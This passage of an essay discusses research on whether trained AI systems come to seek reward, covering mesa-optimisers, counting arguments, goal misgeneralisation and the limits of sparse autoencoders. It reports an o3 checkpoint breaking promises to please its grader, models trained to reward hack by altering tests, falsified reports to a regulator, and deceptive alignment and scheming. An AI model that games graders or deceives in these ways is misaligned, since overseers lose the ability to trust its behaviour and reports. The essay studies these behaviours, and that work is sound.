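| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
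|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests that would fail unless it used the tool, so it made the promise but used the tool anyway.

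The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before in both conditions. The researchers suspect that the documents' frequent discussion of honesty had some effect whatever the grader favored. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap between the conditions for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

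### Checking the instrument

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this result to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it means a gap in the grader's favour can survive some training in the other direction.

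They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. This training raised the average gap for one coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so these models seem to have learned something more general than how to change tests.

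The late checkpoint might remember the documents better, and it did mention them more often in its reasoning. When the researchers counted only answers in which the model correctly recalled who preferred what, the gap still grew, but on the ten task sets they had added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The gap also grew among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the increase.

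These checks concern coding style. For honesty, the researchers compared only the grader with leadership, at two checkpoints, so they can't show that the late checkpoint would have ignored a similar dispute between other parties, such as leadership and users. All the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks are short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody looked for. Because these checkpoints had no safety training, their rates of broken promises do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

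### Guessing the purpose of the test

People who take part in psychology experiments often guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, sometimes without meaning to. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that prompt this. Some observers of the o3 run think something similar happens to language models. A model's training data includes text about graders and alignment tests, so the model can often guess what a test is checking. Acting on the guess tends to raise its score, and reinforcement learning strengthens the habit even if the model has no desire for reward.

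An earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of the same run fits this explanation. The share of transcripts in which the model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. In the 2026 experiment, the tasks themselves did not mention the conflict between grader and leadership, so the model had fewer cues that this was being tested. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs that a model suspected its new beliefs were planted and found one, though a model could suspect this without writing it down.

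Demand characteristics are a serious alternative to the explanation that the late checkpoint was scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal of its own. They conflict less with reward-seeking as the group defines it, because a model that guesses what its grader wants and then does it fits the definition. The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict when there is no grader. A model with a general desire for approval might look for one, while a model with a habit triggered by tests should stop when nothing looks like a test. Nearly all the o3 tasks resemble tests or training, so they can't distinguish the two.

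### What the 2026 result changes

In 2022 Turner saw no strong reason to focus on the possibility that AI systems would mainly pursue reward, but there is one now. Christiano argued that reinforcement learning would favour attention to the grader over time, and in this run it apparently did. A developer can no longer assume that a model that keeps its promises in a test would still keep them if it believed something different about the grader.

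The result does not show that wanting reward follows from the definition of reinforcement learning. If it did, both checkpoints should have shown it, but the early checkpoint, which came from the same run and had also learned by reward, had a gap of only 16 points. Reward-seeking looks like something a model may learn to varying degrees, depending on what it already knows and how much its training rewards guessing.

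The experiment also doesn't show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the late checkpoint both completed the task and pleased the grader when it broke its promise. In an example that comes closer, the researchers asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt included a stray block of data stating that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. However, the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, and the model may have treated the block as another instruction.

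### The five questions

Reinforcement learning was well established before Bostrom described its agents as reward maximisers. But he and Hutter knew it as a mathematical theory and were not training neural networks with it, so they borrowed a tool they did not use in their daily work. Radar engineers played a similar part in signal detection theory. Gigerenzer's claim about acceptance has some support from Turner's experience, because Turner's training in the field had made it seem natural to infer that these agents maximise reward. Turner also recalls the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defending that inference in a talk, though Bengio later seemed to soften it.

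Familiarity with reinforcement learning also led some researchers away from the theory that AI systems want reward. Anyone who programs a policy gradient can see that reward is a multiplier in the update. In 2019 Eric Drexler wrote that rewards guide training and are not a source of value to the agents it produces. The same year, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues distinguished the objective of training from the objective of the trained system. When Turner's essay appeared, Hubinger and van Merwijk both commented that its main point was already in their paper. Turner replied that senior researchers were still making the mistake in conversation with him.

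The theory takes almost all of its structure from reinforcement learning. The reward signal becomes what the system wants, the expected sum of future rewards becomes its measure of how good an outcome is, and the best possible policy becomes a description of how it will behave. Because reinforcement learning is used to train AI systems, this resemblance alone is not evidence against the theory.

The clearest inherited assumption is that training finds the best policy. Early reinforcement learning dealt mostly with problems small enough for a program to keep a table of every situation, and mathematicians could prove that training on such problems would find the best policy. Turner considers the focus on optimal policies a leftover from that period. The focus was more reasonable in the mid-2010s, when the most admired systems, such as AlphaGo, searched for the moves with the highest estimated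 value. A language model trained by policy gradient need not contain such a search.

The theory has changed what data researchers collect. They now count how often models mention graders, and they design tasks in which the grader disagrees with everyone else. This creates some risk of the circularity that worried Gigerenzer and Sturm. Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. With this method, the gap did not grow from the early to the late checkpoint, and on many comparisons it shrank. They distrust the method partly because it did not show the increase they expected.

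The researchers also have better reasons to trust the document-based method over the prompt method. Some models' responses identified the prompt as a test, and the late checkpoint had become worse at following instructions generally, which would shrink its gap whatever its motives. The document-based method also passed most of its checks on models with known preferences. But the prompt method recovered known preferences too, when the researchers told a model which party to favour. The evidence for an increase in reward-seeking therefore comes from only one of two methods with conflicting results, and another group should repeat the measurement on a different training run.

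Some independent evidence comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represented how easily it could exploit a training task. The report also found that this representation and unspoken reasoning about graders both grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to counteract the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This experiment is closer to the laser experiments on dopamine than to the textbook definition. It shows that a representation of the grader can affect what a model does, but not whether the model would give up a completed task for the reward alone.

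## Gradient descent as a theory of how AI systems acquire goals

Developers use gradient descent to train nearly all neural networks, with or without rewards, and people often describe it as an optimiser that searches for a good network. Some alignment researchers have applied the same description to the trained network, suggesting that it might also be an optimiser, whose objective differs from the one its developers chose.

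### One step of gradient descent

At each step, the training procedure changes the weights θ by

Δθ = −η × ∇L(θ).

L(θ) is the loss on the current batch of examples, and η is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇L(θ), gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it from the weights makes the loss go down.

Suppose a tiny network scores the objects in a maze, and an agent walks towards the object with the highest score. The network has a weight d for doors and a weight r for red things, and adds up whichever apply. In training, every door is red and nothing else is. The developers want a red door to score 1, so the loss is

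L = (d + r − 1)².

Both weights start at 0, so the loss is 1. The slope for each weight is 2(d + r − 1), which is −2 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.36. After many steps, both settle at 0.5. If r had started at 0.6, each weight would have risen by 0.2, leaving d at 0.2 and r at 0.8. Both networks give a red door the correct score. But the first gives a blue door and a red ball the same score, while the second scores the ball higher, so the agent goes to the ball.

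Gradient descent calculated slopes at the current weights; it did not compare these two networks. The training data did not separate doors from red things, and gradient descent never calculated what the network would do about a blue door. It also did not put a copy of the loss function into the network.

### From a search to a searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A learning algorithm fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. So does a program that chooses between plans by comparing their predicted results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching.

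"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word the paper translates as "below". It calls the network's objective the mesa-objective.

| | Training | Mesa-optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| What does the searching | Gradient descent | The trained network |
| What it searches through | Possible weights | Possible actions or plans |
| What it scores them by | Loss or reward | Mesa-objective |
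| What comes out | A network | An action |

The network's objective need not match the training objective. A network trained to reach doors that all happen to be red might have the objective of reaching red things, and its developers would not notice until it met a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two objectives match inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that reflects what the developers want. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a network understands its training well enough to score highly only as a means to some other end.

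They thought training was more likely to produce a searching network when tasks vary a lot, and illustrated this with a small mathematical model. Suppose training can do P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidates, and has to prepare the network for N situations that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. Training spreads the remaining bits over the N situations, so the total for each one is

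(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P is 100 and f(x) is x², for example, the best value of x is 1 for two situations and 5 for ten. Building a network that searches is more useful when the world is more varied.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. An especially relevant one is that the work of training and the work of the network are the same kind of thing, since the formula adds them together. The model therefore assumes that gradient descent and the network are alike, so it can't be used to show that they are. Hubinger and colleagues also note that training might fail to produce a network that searches, because gradient descent moves in small steps and a search algorithm may be useless until most of it is in place.

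### What the theory took from the tool

Three features of a mesa-optimiser have counterparts in training: a single objective, a search, and a goal that can be stated without describing behaviour. Developers write down a loss function before the network has done anything. Similarly, the mesa-objective is supposed to exist inside the network, whatever the network is doing. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the "behavioral objective", the goal an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in this sense, because an observer could infer that its goal is to behave like a bottle cap.

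Networks may not have goals of this separable kind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts researchers who attribute goals to a model because doing so helps predict its behaviour with those who look for goals as distinct states inside it, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, two researchers with complete access to a network's weights could still disagree about which goals it has.

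Hubinger and colleagues thought most networks of the time were collections of well-tuned rules of thumb rather than optimisers. They also acknowledged assuming that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, and said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

The resemblance to gradient descent is also fairly loose. Gradient descent follows slopes, while the networks described in the theory would compare possible plans, much as chess programs compare possible moves. The general idea of an optimiser seems to come from gradient descent, but the details seem to be modelled on planning programs.

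### Evolution as a precedent

Gradient descent was not the only source of the theory. According to Hubinger and colleagues, earlier writers had discussed "optimization daemons", a term that came out of conversations about humans and evolution. The argument from evolution goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes.
2. It produced people who want things like food and sex, which used to go along with passing on genes. Few people care about their genes as such.
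3. In the modern world these have come apart, and people use contraception.
4. Gradient descent also shapes the inside of a system according to its outward performance.
5. A capable AI system will therefore probably want things that went along with its training objective, and may pursue them in unwelcome ways once it has new options.

Hubinger and colleagues offered this only as an "evocative analogy" and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to argue that the link between training and the resulting desires is complicated, and add that developers will miss some of the complications or be unable to fix them.

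In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and innate rewards, but it doesn't pass on what the brain has learned. The learners "all get deleted", as Pope puts it, and the next generation has to start again. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights, which hold what the network has learned.

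Pope thinks that our taste for ice cream tells us little about how a trained AI system will behave in new surroundings, because a modern child is a new learner who eats ice cream and gets an innate reward for it. The lesson for developers would be not to reward actions they don't want, although Pope admits this is hard when the rewards come from another trained model. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them value it, whereas language models do learn concepts of what people value.

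*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes dog breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the surroundings and the behaviour they reward. Most breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked. But the essay doesn't treat this as proof of safety, since superintelligent dogs might still replace us with owners who played with them more.

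Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution works through a genome and gradient descent does not. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, they argue that this difference makes AI less likely to develop human-like values. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is useful, so evolution sometimes produced people who really cared about honesty and friendship, which was simpler. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a system that sounds friendly without being friendly.

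This is a reasonable warning about taking friendly talk at face value. But it relies on an explanation of human friendship that, as they acknowledge, biologists have not settled. They also concede Pope's main point, that the outcome depends on how each process works. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed the same difference in 2019. They thought that having to encode a brain's design in a limited amount of DNA might favour the evolution of brains that search, and that deep learning had no such limit.

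Other replies defend the use of evolution more generally. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the history, arguing that it is misleading to claim each generation's learning died with it. If animals passed on some of what they learned, evolution was a little more like continuous training than Pope allows.

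Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. Pope's objection doesn't refute this, but we can't infer from a single example how often it will happen under gradient descent. The language of evolution can also mislead people about how gradient descent works. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page on the book's website, describes training as "a simple optimizer tweaking a hundred billion numbers by trial and error". Trial and error describes mutation well, but gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight.

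### Counting the networks that fit

Another argument tries to predict the result of training from the number of possible results. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form. If a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to goals, the argument says:

1. Networks with many different goals would do equally well in training.
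2. Far more of these goals are bad than good from the developers' point of view.
3. Nothing in training favours the good ones.
4. Training will therefore probably produce a network with a bad goal.

In a report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument that there are a great many possible schemers, because almost any long-term goal could give an AI system a reason to behave well in training so that it can pursue the goal later.

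In 2024 Nora Belrose and Pope replied with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which makes a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more give arbitrary answers elsewhere than generalise. Counting them would lead us to expect trained networks to be nearly useless on anything new, but in practice they often generalise well. Belrose and Pope blame this failed prediction on the habit of treating all possibilities as equally likely when we know of no reason to favour any of them.

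The red-door example has the same problem. Infinitely many pairs of weights add up to 1, and in almost all of them the weight for doors differs from the weight for red things. Yet gradient descent starting from zero always ends with two equal weights.

Some readers answered that overfitting used to be a problem, and that researchers avoid it now only because they learned how. Nobody has yet worked out how to avoid scheming. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fully explain why neural networks succeed. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions even when researchers add no penalty for complexity.

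Hubinger denied ever making the argument that Belrose and Pope attacked. Hubinger's own version is based on simplicity, which Carlsmith explains is measured by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Short programs tend to generalise, so an argument that favours them doesn't wrongly predict overfitting. It predicts scheming only if schemers are simpler than the alternatives. Belrose doubted that we can learn anything about neural networks by reasoning about abstract computer programs.

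Both sides of this exchange ended up arguing about what gradient descent favours, which counting alone can't settle. But Belrose and Pope's comparison doesn't show that training will produce good goals either, because a network can do well on new examples of a familiar kind and still pursue the wrong thing when circumstances change.

### Coins and mazes

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

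Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem, so anyone who had anticipated it could easily have prevented it. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents contained a search process or an objective, because a habit of heading right would have produced the same behaviour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect much more systematically. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in small mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 objects, and they trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, chosen from eight, for a total of 108 agents.

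Brown and Young tested the agents by putting each one in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and ran 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had taught them to choose between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back.

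Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the second object's other feature much less. This resembles Kamin's blocking experiments, in which rats that already expected an outcome from one cue learned little about another.

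Brown and Young took inspiration from Rescorla's work on animal learning when they built a model to predict the agents' preferences from their training. The model replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates training by moving these numbers in the direction that would earn more reward. It also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for agents confusing features with one another. Each stage of training moves the numbers in roughly a straight line until the training object reaches a certain value, as in the red-door example. If an agent already values red, the numbers don't have to move as far, so the agent learns less about doors.

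After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order. The experiments used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each sequence of objects, and the influence of shape probably comes from the type of image-processing network Brown and Young chose.

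These agents came to value the features of their training goal to different degrees, rather than acquiring the goal as a single unit, as the picture of one optimiser producing another might suggest. Brown and Young could predict the agents' preferences from the way gradient descent works, without assuming that the agents searched for anything. This contradicts a simple counting argument, which assumes that preferences are a random draw from everything that fits the training data.

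### Selection without an inner optimiser

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about the motives of much more capable systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from "cognitive patterns", which are computations in a network that affect its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the system expects to bring about some result. Mallen and Shlegeris use motivations to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network has any mechanism structured like one.

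A researcher judges how strongly training would favour a motivation by diagramming the causes that lead from the system's actions to that motivation's influence after training. Suppose a coding system earns reward for passing tests, some of which contain mistakes, and for getting high grades from another model. A system motivated to write correct code, as its developers intended, would miss the reward for passing the faulty tests, so training would favour other motivations.

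Three kinds of motivation do best in this model:

- Fitness-seekers want influence after training, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want influence as a means to something else, such as a long-term plan.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together earn a high reward.

Ideal fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave alike in training, so the model's predictions also depend on which of them training would find most easily. Fitness-seekers and schemers are simpler because they have a single goal for every situation. Schemers can have a wider range of goals, which brings back the counting argument as one consideration among several, but they waste effort working out why reward is useful to them. Kludges may be quicker because they need less reasoning. What a language model learned from text before reinforcement learning also matters, and still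 seems to strongly shape how current models behave.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why developers should not think only about reward-seeking. Developers could honestly offer a system control over its own reward in a test where accepting might prevent its release. A system that wants reward should accept if it believes the offer, revealing its motive, while one that wants influence after release should refuse. Developers who notice reward-seeking and train against it may therefore end up with influence-seeking they don't notice. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 did not try to distinguish these motives, and either could lead a model to side with its grader.

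The behavioral selection model avoids assuming an inner search, but this makes it harder to test. If motivations are only summaries of behaviour, then ideal behaviour in training cannot distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer. The choice between them depends on rough judgements about simplicity and speed, which nobody has measured for a large language model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how systems might change their motives by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raises the question of what happens when systems keep learning after release, since selection would then never stop.

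In a rival account based on the same training method, Anthropic proposed in 2026 that a language model is like an author or actor who can simulate a vast range of characters, and that the assistant people talk to is one of them. A researcher who accepts this would look for the assistant's goals in the character it plays. Researchers can therefore start from gradient descent and reach different theories of goals, just as Simon and McCarthy started from the computer and reached different theories of thought.

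### How far the causal defence holds

Gradient descent was routine long before 2019, but the worry about learned optimisers came partly from an analogy with evolution, so the evidence that the tool came before the theory is mixed. Gigerenzer's claim that people more readily accept theories based on tools they use is more plausible here, because researchers who minimise a loss every day at work may readily believe that a system has an objective. Nobody seems to have tested this. The theory clearly borrows its broad structure from gradient descent, though the search it describes inside the network is more like a chess program's.

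The theory led researchers to collect useful new data from situations where two things that always occurred together in training no longer did. There is some risk of circularity, because Brown and Young's agents could only reach one object, reach the other or run out of time, so any goal they had would show up as a preference between objects. But the preferences could have been inconsistent, which would have made the theory less plausible.

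One inherited assumption is that a system has a single, fixed objective. Developers usually hold the loss function constant during a training run, then stop training and release the network. But current language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and the maze experiments suggest that something from each stage can remain. Systems that learn after release would weaken the assumption further.

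To get independent evidence of an inner objective, researchers would need to find the objective in a network, change it, and correctly predict what the system pursues instead. Anthropic's experiment on the representation of the grader goes some way towards this, but it did not look for a search process inside the network. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard even to tell whether a given network was an optimiser, because the term had no precise general definition and researchers could see little of what networks were doing.

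Defenders of the theory can point out that gradient descent does form the network. This supports theories about how training changes a system, such as Brown and Young's account of why old preferences persist, but gives much less support to the idea that the network is also an optimiser. Gradient descent also produces image classifiers, which generally don't search for anything. Whether a particular network searches depends on whether searching helped with its training tasks and whether gradient descent could develop that ability in small steps.

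## Sparse autoencoders as a theory of what models represent

To find an objective inside a trained network, researchers would first need a way to read its activations. The best-known instrument for this is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions, or features. Some researchers have hoped to use it to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", an ambition quoted in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). A complete list of features might let developers check that a model will never lie.

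A sparse autoencoder measures a network but does not help form it, so any claim that the features it lists match the network's own representations needs evidence.

### Taking an activation apart

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a longer list z of m weights:

z = σ(Ex + b).

E is a table of numbers and b a list of numbers, both learned in training, and σ replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

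x̂ = Dz + c.

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and z gives how much of each direction to add. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with up to 98,304 directions for the small language model GPT-2, whose activations have only 768 numbers each.

With so many directions to choose from, an autoencoder could rebuild the same activation in countless ways. Training favours those that use few directions, by minimising

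L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total weight, and λ sets how much error to accept for a smaller total. The penalty also distorts the weights. If an activation lies one unit along a single direction, the best weight minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the weight is 0.9 instead of 1. A newer design called TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

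Researchers usually have a language model describe what the passages where each direction is active have in common. They then test the description by having a language model use it to predict where the direction will be active in other text, which produces an interpretability score.

### Directions in a crowded space

The method rests on two hypotheses about neural networks. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write this as

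x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction and each f, which can't be negative, is the strength of the concept. The decoder has exactly this form.

The superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2022, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly, but a network can tolerate this because most concepts are absent from most passages, so two that interfere rarely occur together.

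*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a sparse autoencoder can misrepresent features that occur together. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder's estimates of the strengths are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. In a simplified mathematical setting, Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder recovers the true features in general only if they are so rare that two almost never occur at once.

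### From the visual cortex to language models

The mathematics comes from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain represents an image by activating only a few neurons out of many, which they called sparse coding. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) credits them with showing that sparse coding could explain the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which are the patterns of light those cells respond to.

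Olshausen and Field could compare the parts their model learned with recordings physiologists had already made from simple cells. Researchers who study language models usually have no separate measurement like this, since the autoencoder's long list of weights exists only in the autoencoder. They turned to autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons a poor guide to the features.

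### Four directions around a circle

Even a perfect reconstruction may not reveal which directions a network uses. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at 0°, 6 a.m. at 90°, noon at 180° and 6 p.m. at 270°. An autoencoder with a direction at each of these four angles can rebuild every point on the circle exactly. So can one whose four directions are all turned by 45°. A point at 30°, or 2 a.m., gets these weights:

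| Directions | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | .866 on 0° and .5 on 90° | 1.366 |
| 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | .966 on 45° and .259 on 315° | 1.225 |

The second set has the smaller penalty here, but at 75° the first set does. Both sums average about 1.273 around the whole circle. If the network uses all times of day equally, the loss favors neither set, and the random starting point of training may determine which one the autoencoder learns. One researcher would then report features for midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., and another would report 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. Both lists would look sensible, even though the network contains only the circle.

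The number of directions affects the penalty. With all eight available, the same point has coefficients of .366 on the 0° direction and .707 on the 45° direction, which sum to only 1.073. The sparsity penalty therefore favours cutting the circle into finer pieces, and how fine the pieces are depends on how many directions the researcher allowed.

### Different seeds, different sizes

Paulo and Belrose looked for this kind of arbitrariness in real networks. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets their starting weights. An algorithm paired each direction in one autoencoder with a partner in the other. They counted a direction as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

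The two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 directions. The two for the larger Llama 3 8B, which had about 131,000 directions each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35% of an autoencoder's directions appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had high interpretability scores, so a researcher couldn't have told them apart from the shared directions by their descriptions.

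How many directions two autoencoders share depends on the training method and the text. The overlap rose with longer training and fell with more directions, and older designs that use the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that autoencoders become unstable when researchers train them on text unfamiliar to the network. For Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders shared 13% of their directions after training on a set of instructions and 29% after training on text the model had written. But in five other models, training on each model's own text gave no such advantage over ordinary web text. The overlap also varied between models, from 54% for GPT-2 to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B on one collection of ordinary text.

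Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each direction from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing the unstable directions harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable directions also mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of the stable ones.

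Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions, taken together, occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. We would expect this from the circle, where the region is real but the choice of directions within it is arbitrary. However, the region took up roughly 60% of the available dimensions by their measure, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance. The result also comes from GPT-2, for which Cho and colleagues found much more agreement than for Llama 3.1 8B.

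Leask and colleagues varied the autoencoder's size instead of its seed. They added directions from larger autoencoders to smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some directions improved it, so the smaller autoencoders had missed something. One of these, for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an autoencoder half the size. Other directions overlapped with what the smaller autoencoder already had, and some resembled several of its directions at once.

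The sparsity penalty can explain why an autoencoder learns combinations of features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each separately. An autoencoder with six directions can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with nine can give each coloured shape its own direction and use only one at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

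To see whether real directions were combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first. It described each one as a combination of about four of 2,304 new directions, and accounted for 55% of the variance. A direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the direction out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

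This shows that some items on the first list can be divided further. The same may be true of the second list, because it comes from the same kind of instrument, also designed to use few parts, and it leaves almost half the variance unexplained.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested the interpretability score itself. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, which left the models unable to do anything useful with language. They then trained autoencoders on the models' activations, described a sample of the directions and scored the descriptions.

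In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models, especially the larger ones. One direction in a randomised network responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". In a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of many distinct items that each appear rarely, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. An autoencoder can then find "small" in the activations because the word was in the input.

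Another of their measurements did distinguish trained models from random ones. Directions from later layers were less tied to a single word than those from earlier layers, but only in trained models. Training does seem to produce more abstract representations, which the interpretability score does not capture. Chess may be an easier case for the method. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders recovered far more structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one.

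Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and put the randomness in the autoencoder. They froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or kept the decoder's directions close to where they had started. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
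| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
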